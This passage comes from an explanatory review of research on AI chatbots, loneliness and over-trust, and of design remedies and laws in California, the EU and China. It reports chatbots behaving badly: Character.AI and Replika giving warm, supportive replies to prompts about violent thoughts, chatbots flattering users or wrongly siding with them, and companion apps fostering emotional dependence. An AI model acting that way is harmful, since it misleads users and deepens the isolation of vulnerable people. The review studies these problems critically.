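Surprisingly, about 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than company, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI takes the place of small exchanges between people, such as asking a colleague how to do something. About 8% of the written comments from the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which might also happen if people gave up any other app, and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

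If AI harms wellbeing by replacing small exchanges between people, the harm may have little to do with how human-like the AI seems. People could still ask a chatbot with a flat, robotic tone the questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. Making chatbots less warm might therefore not reduce loneliness.

The participants knew what they were giving up, and some may have felt they should report a better social life. The comparison group stopped for one day, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The sample also excluded people unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the most attached to it.

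Two weeks after the trial, the loneliness gap had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. But only 66% of the one-day group answered this last survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group, and uneven dropout can create or hide a difference. People in the two-week group also said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference, so it is unclear what would have kept them less lonely.

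### Studies over several months

Researchers studying longer periods mostly have to rely on observation rather than experiments. They can reduce the risk of reverse causation by surveying the same people repeatedly. They usually test whether earlier chatbot use predicts later loneliness, adjusting for how lonely each person already was, and then whether earlier loneliness predicts later chatbot use, adjusting for earlier use.

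In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They asked how often people used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions. They measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and a broader measure of social connection.

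| Question | Emotional isolation | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse later? | Yes | No significant effect |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Both could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would increase each other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that the two measures differ because social connection is more stable, so a few months of chatbot use would hardly shift it. That is plausible, but a result that appears with one question and not with a longer measure could also be chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution in drawing strong conclusions.

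The researchers also tested whether events such as a breakup or a move lead to both loneliness and chatbot use, which could explain the link between them. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that major life events did not predict more chatbot use, which counts against this explanation. Slower changes, such as drifting away from friends or becoming depressed, could still produce the same link. Fewer than half of the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys.

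In a study of Chinese students, feeling supported by AI was linked to both less and more loneliness. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third than their earlier answers would predict. But they were also more anxious about dealing with people at the next survey after reporting that support, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. They were more anxious than other students who had started at the same level. This doesn't mean that AI users as a group became more anxious, because average social anxiety fell during the semester.

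The direct benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from family and friends. Hu suggests that these students may use a chatbot to sort out their feelings and prepare to ask someone for help, while students without support have nobody to ask. Hu did not measure whether students saw other people less, so this explanation remains a guess.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Hu's method can't separate changes within one student from lasting differences between students, and a stricter model that can separate them failed to produce a solution. Hu recruited whole classes but didn't record which class each student was in, so the results may look more certain than they are. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. Average scores were almost identical at the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread), but the share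 of students above the screening threshold was 55% at one and 73% at the other.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and concluded that sustained companionship use predicts lower wellbeing because users have less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. Having only two surveys also makes it difficult to show that companionship use reduced human contact, which then lowered wellbeing. Lower wellbeing might have come first and made people see their friends less.

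*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people who didn't use it. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Replika users' posts came to focus more on relationships but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Yet many of the 18 users the researchers interviewed said they had turned to an AI companion when they were lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. If the Reddit users did the same, some of the distress in their posts may come from whatever led them to Replika. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully solve this, because someone may start using Replika after a breakup they haven't yet written about.

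### Who gains and who loses

People with few human ties could benefit most from a chatbot, and perhaps also be harmed most. In Guangzhou and Japan, AI companionship was most strongly linked to feeling better among isolated or lonely people. But in Hu's study, students with little human support got no significant benefit, and Stanford HAI reports lower wellbeing among Character.AI users who have small social networks and seek emotional support on the platform.

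The results may differ because a chatbot replaces less human contact for an older person who rarely leaves home than for a student who lives among hundreds of possible friends. This would fit the trial in which texting another student worked better than texting Sam. No trial has tested this explanation by giving the same chatbot to isolated people with and without realistic chances to meet others. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but she says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

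A chatbot can also help people approach each other. In another experiment that Dunn describes, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half of them practised it with an AI, while the others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who practised were more likely to have the real conversation.

The evidence that AI harms heavy users is weaker than headlines suggest. Heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so heavy use may not be the cause. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away, people who had held their accounts for longer benefited more, but people who had used it for longer each day did not. This suggests that how long people have used AI matters more than how much they use it each day. But most of these participants used ChatGPT for work, so the result may not apply to someone who talks to an AI companion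 for three hours a night.

People with clinical symptoms may benefit from a chatbot that experts designed to treat them. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, which psychiatrists and psychologists helped to train on dialogues that imitate cognitive behavioural therapy. Of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating, 106 received access to Therabot and daily prompts to use it for four weeks. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that their symptoms fell by a clinically significant amount. The others were on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show whether the improvement came from the therapy or just from regular attention. The trial also provides little evidence about companion apps.

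Researchers know least about adolescents. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The trials recruited adults and university students, whose friendships and social skills are more developed, so their results, whether reassuring or worrying, don't transfer directly to a 14-year-old. It would be hard to justify assigning teenagers to use an AI companion for months. Researchers could instead ask teenagers who already use one to take a break of one day or two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults, and see whether they spend the time with friends or alone.

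## Which design changes, notices and laws reduce over-trust?

Companies and lawmakers can remind people that a chatbot is a machine, make it less warm, change how it presents answers or limit how people use it. Any of these could make a chatbot seem less human without helping people spot its mistakes. A useful remedy has to improve people's wellbeing or help them match their trust to the chatbot's reliability.

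Over-reliance can fall without trust becoming better calibrated. The table compares the warm chatbot from the invented example in the section on terms with two possible remedies, whose numbers are also invented. The warm chatbot's user gets 60% of the rejected questions right when answering alone.

| | No warning | Same warning on every answer | Warning mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
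| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 78 | 62 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 2.5% | 22.5% | 5% |
| Final score | 81.6 | 77.6 | 85.6 |

The general warning reduces over-reliance but lowers the user's score by four points, because the user rejects 16 more right answers and only four more wrong ones. The selective warning reduces over-reliance further and raises the score.

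### Notices that the user is talking to AI

A notice corrects the belief that a person is writing the replies, which helps to prevent impersonation and fraud. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) gives notices the broader purpose of helping people to avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust.

A notice is unlikely to do that when users already know they are talking to AI. The tenant knew, and she still sent the letter without opening her lease. A notice is also the same whether the answer below it is right or wrong, so at best it works like the general warning in the table. It may be less effective than that, because in experiments by Jones and colleagues, most people with an AI adviser guessed that it was AI, and they still followed its advice more often than others followed a human's.

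Repeated reminders could also harm users' privacy. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports the argument that people whom a chatbot reminds that it is artificial may tell it more intimate things, and that the law doesn't protect those disclosures as it protects what people tell a doctor or a lawyer. Despite their worry about lonely users, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully, according to UW-Milwaukee.

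The average effect may be small, since Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between disclosure to machines and to humans. Michigan State University (2026) says the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. The cases for and against repeated reminders are still mostly untested. A trial could randomly assign companion chatbot users to get one notice at the start or hourly reminders, then compare their distress, disclosure and dependence after several months.

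### Changing the chatbot's manner

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that a notice can't undo the impression created by the rest of a chatbot's design. Someone can know that a chatbot has no feelings and still feel that it understands them. One of the researchers sent the same ten prompts to six chatbots and recorded features such as affirming language, memory and human-like names. Character.AI and Replika sometimes gave warm, supportive replies to prompts about violent thoughts. Bhat and Long want interfaces that make clear what the system is and isn't.

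Their audit describes the features but doesn't test whether removing them changes anyone's trust. They object to text that appears gradually, as if the chatbot were typing, because they say the full reply is usually ready almost at once. But a language model produces its reply piece by piece, so the gradual display often shows the text as it arrives. Showing the whole reply instantly might even increase trust, since people tend to judge faster answers to be more confident.

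Removing a name or an informal tone probably does little to calibrate users' trust, since such features made almost no difference to trust in the six-country experiment. Removing warmth is more promising, as the experiment with six factual questions suggests that a plainer style could reduce over-reliance, although it might also increase under-reliance.

The case for removing claims of feelings is stronger for wellbeing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions, the warmest of which claimed to have feelings, increased attachment with no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. People found the cold versions less engaging, but that gap had shrunk by more than half by the twentieth conversation. Because the trial changed several features together, we can't tell how much of the attachment came from the claims of feelings.

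### Changing the answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them using a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. They must therefore have gained more by rejecting wrong answers than they lost by rejecting any right ones, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

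Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the first-person wording works better. But saying "I" can help people to doubt a system even if it makes the system sound more like a person, which is a reason not to remove human-like language on principle.

A chatbot's expressions of doubt help users only if they appear on its wrong answers. Models seldom give their wrong answers low confidence ratings, so a chatbot that warned users only when its own rating was low would give no warning about most of its mistakes.

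*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But sources can also mislead people, as when web pages repeated the chatbot's mistakes in the experiment with six factual questions.

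Some designs make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. One design required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that keeps whatever users like best would probably drop them. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others.

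A step like this could be small. Before telling the tenant how long her notice period is, the chatbot could ask her to copy in the clause from her lease. This would be about as friendly as asking where she is moving to, but it would make her look at the document where she could find the mistake.

Srinivasan and Thomason had an AI give reasons for its answer when a person's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice) by up to 38%. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. However, participants reported their trust after each case, whereas a commercial chatbot would usually have to estimate it from what people type.

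Feedback can help or harm, depending on whether people have already seen the AI make a mistake. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, it protected people whose AI had been wrong before. But if the AI had always been right, people accepted its wrong fifth answer more often with feedback than without it. They had reasonably learned that the AI was usually right, but this left them less prepared for an exception. A record of past accuracy therefore needs to be specific to the task, and even then it can't identify the next mistake.

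### Breaks, referrals and company rules

A reminder to take a break helps only if people use a chatbot for long enough to see it. California requires one every three hours for users a company knows are minors, and China requires one after every two hours of continuous use. Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial would not normally have seen either reminder.

A longer break had a small benefit in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but the participants had agreed to stop using AI, and most had used it for work. Cutting off someone who depends on an AI companion could have a very different effect, as the reaction to Replika's update suggests. Introducing limits gradually and with warning would reduce the risk of a similar reaction.

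The companies' own rules are mostly meant to keep chatbots from replacing the people in users' lives. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has had a section on users' real-world ties since October 2025. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude may support someone who relies on it emotionally but should also help that person find other support.

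Both rules allow a chatbot to comfort people, so they avoid some of the drawbacks of making it cold. But they may do little for someone who has nobody else to turn to. To find out whether the rules help, a company would need to measure whether its users see friends more often, not just whether the chatbot suggests it.

### What the laws cover

The table is current as of early December 2026. For Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, it covers only the part on systems that interact with people.

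| Law | Status | Systems covered | Main risks addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet users' social needs | Self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a person, harm to minors |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed on 10 September 2026; main duties start on 1 July 2027 | The same chatbots, mostly when children use them | Emotional dependence, flattery, self-harm |
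| EU, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Deception and over-reliance |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Services that offer sustained emotional interaction | Emotional dependence, manipulation, self-harm |

None of these rules requires a company to measure how often users accept wrong answers. The Chinese measures exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve sustained emotional interaction. SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A plain legal chatbot that misled the tenant might therefore be covered only by the European rule, and the disclosure it requires would give her no new information.

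### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) calls it the first American statute aimed at companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, requires a notice that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. An obviously artificial app may therefore not need to give adults this notice.

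Every operator of a companion chatbot must have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell them that they are interacting with AI
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

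Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but that number won't measure whether anyone got help.

According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to the bill removed the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, which led some supporters to withdraw their support. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about lonely adults, removing the universal reminders may have done some good.

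SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, goes much further for children. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that his case involved conversations with ChatGPT. The law's full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. It also turns off push notifications and, with some exceptions from the age of 16, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

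Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is conscious or has emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering the child excessively. Unlike notices, these rules address the chatbot's behaviour. The rule on flattery could also help users calibrate their trust, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted a chatbot more when it wrongly took their side. But the law defines excessive praise only as praise "disproportionate to the context", so companies and courts will have to work out what that means.

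Under the text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. Lecher's news report simplifies this duty, saying that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A separate rule requires the operator to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has seriously harmed themselves.

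Companies may have no duty to send minors these reminders during the first half of 2027, unless another rule applies. SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. The replacement duties start six months later.

Operators must have an outside audit by January 2029, but those with annual revenue below $500 million, which could include many makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

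The law had broad support. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Lecher reports that OpenAI also backed it. A rule that applies to every company can suit one that wants to limit flattery or long sessions but fears losing users to a competitor that doesn't.

There is little evidence yet that the time limits will improve teenagers' wellbeing. Once the limits start, researchers could compare people just under and just over 18, although other changes, such as leaving school, also happen around that age.

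### The European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies whose AI systems interact with people must design them so that users learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant".

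The European Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases, partly because people stop noticing banners they see too often. It thinks riskier uses, including AI companions, health advice and legal help, are likely to need repeated reminders. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could distress users of companions. A company could reduce this risk by showing reminders between conversations instead of interrupting someone who has just described a bereavement.

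No notice is needed if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines give the example of a coding assistant available only to professional developers. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, but it doesn't help people judge how much to trust the AI, since a programmer who knows that AI wrote the code can still fail to check it.

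The rule also covers AI agents that make bookings or negotiate. They must disclose that they are AI and whom they act for, even though people sometimes cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. Naming the person behind the agent may limit this loss of cooperation by reminding people that the outcome affects somebody else.

### China

China's measures, which five government bodies issued in April 2026, regulate emotional dependence most directly. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, says they are meant to curb emotional dependency on companion bots. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

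Providers must not cater to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. These rules come close to what people who blame the makers want, because they cover a company's aims as well as its chatbot's manner. But companies rarely write down a goal of replacing human contact, so regulators will have to infer it from how the product behaves.

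Other duties are easier to check. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and must remind them again, prominently, if they detect signs of excessive dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and can't prolong the conversation. If a user is in serious danger, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

Minors can't use virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other services of this kind. To apply these rules, providers have to identify minors, which means collecting or inferring more information about people who may be confiding in the service.

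The measures also require providers, where possible, to warn users before shutting down a service. A warning might soften the kind of loss GPT-4o's users described. The requirement wouldn't clearly cover Replika's 2023 update, because the app kept running and only the companion's behaviour changed.

Fines are low, at no more than 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. The power to suspend a service is probably a stronger deterrent. Providers must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

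### What the four views recommend

People who see social responses as automatic have the most reason to remove human-like cues, since they don't expect a notice to override a reflex. California's restrictions on AI systems claiming to have feelings fit this view better than the European notice does. Those who think users discount machines would leave the conversational style alone and focus on showing how well a system performs at each task.

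Defenders of warmth would keep the sympathy and make chatbots firmer about facts. They have the most to lose from repeated reminders and from limits that apply equally to a teenager with many friends and an adult with none. Those who blame the makers would start with their business practices. Gulati and Oliver's proposals for audits and disclosure of commercial aims go beyond SB 243 and Article 50(1). But SB 1119 will require audits and restrict how companies advertise to children.

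People holding any of the four views can support telling users once that they are talking to AI, reducing flattery and making answers easier to check. They disagree most about a companion chatbot that discloses it is AI and doesn't flatter, but is still very warm. Those who see users' response as a reflex still consider that chatbot a risk, while defenders of warmth think designers should aim to build it.
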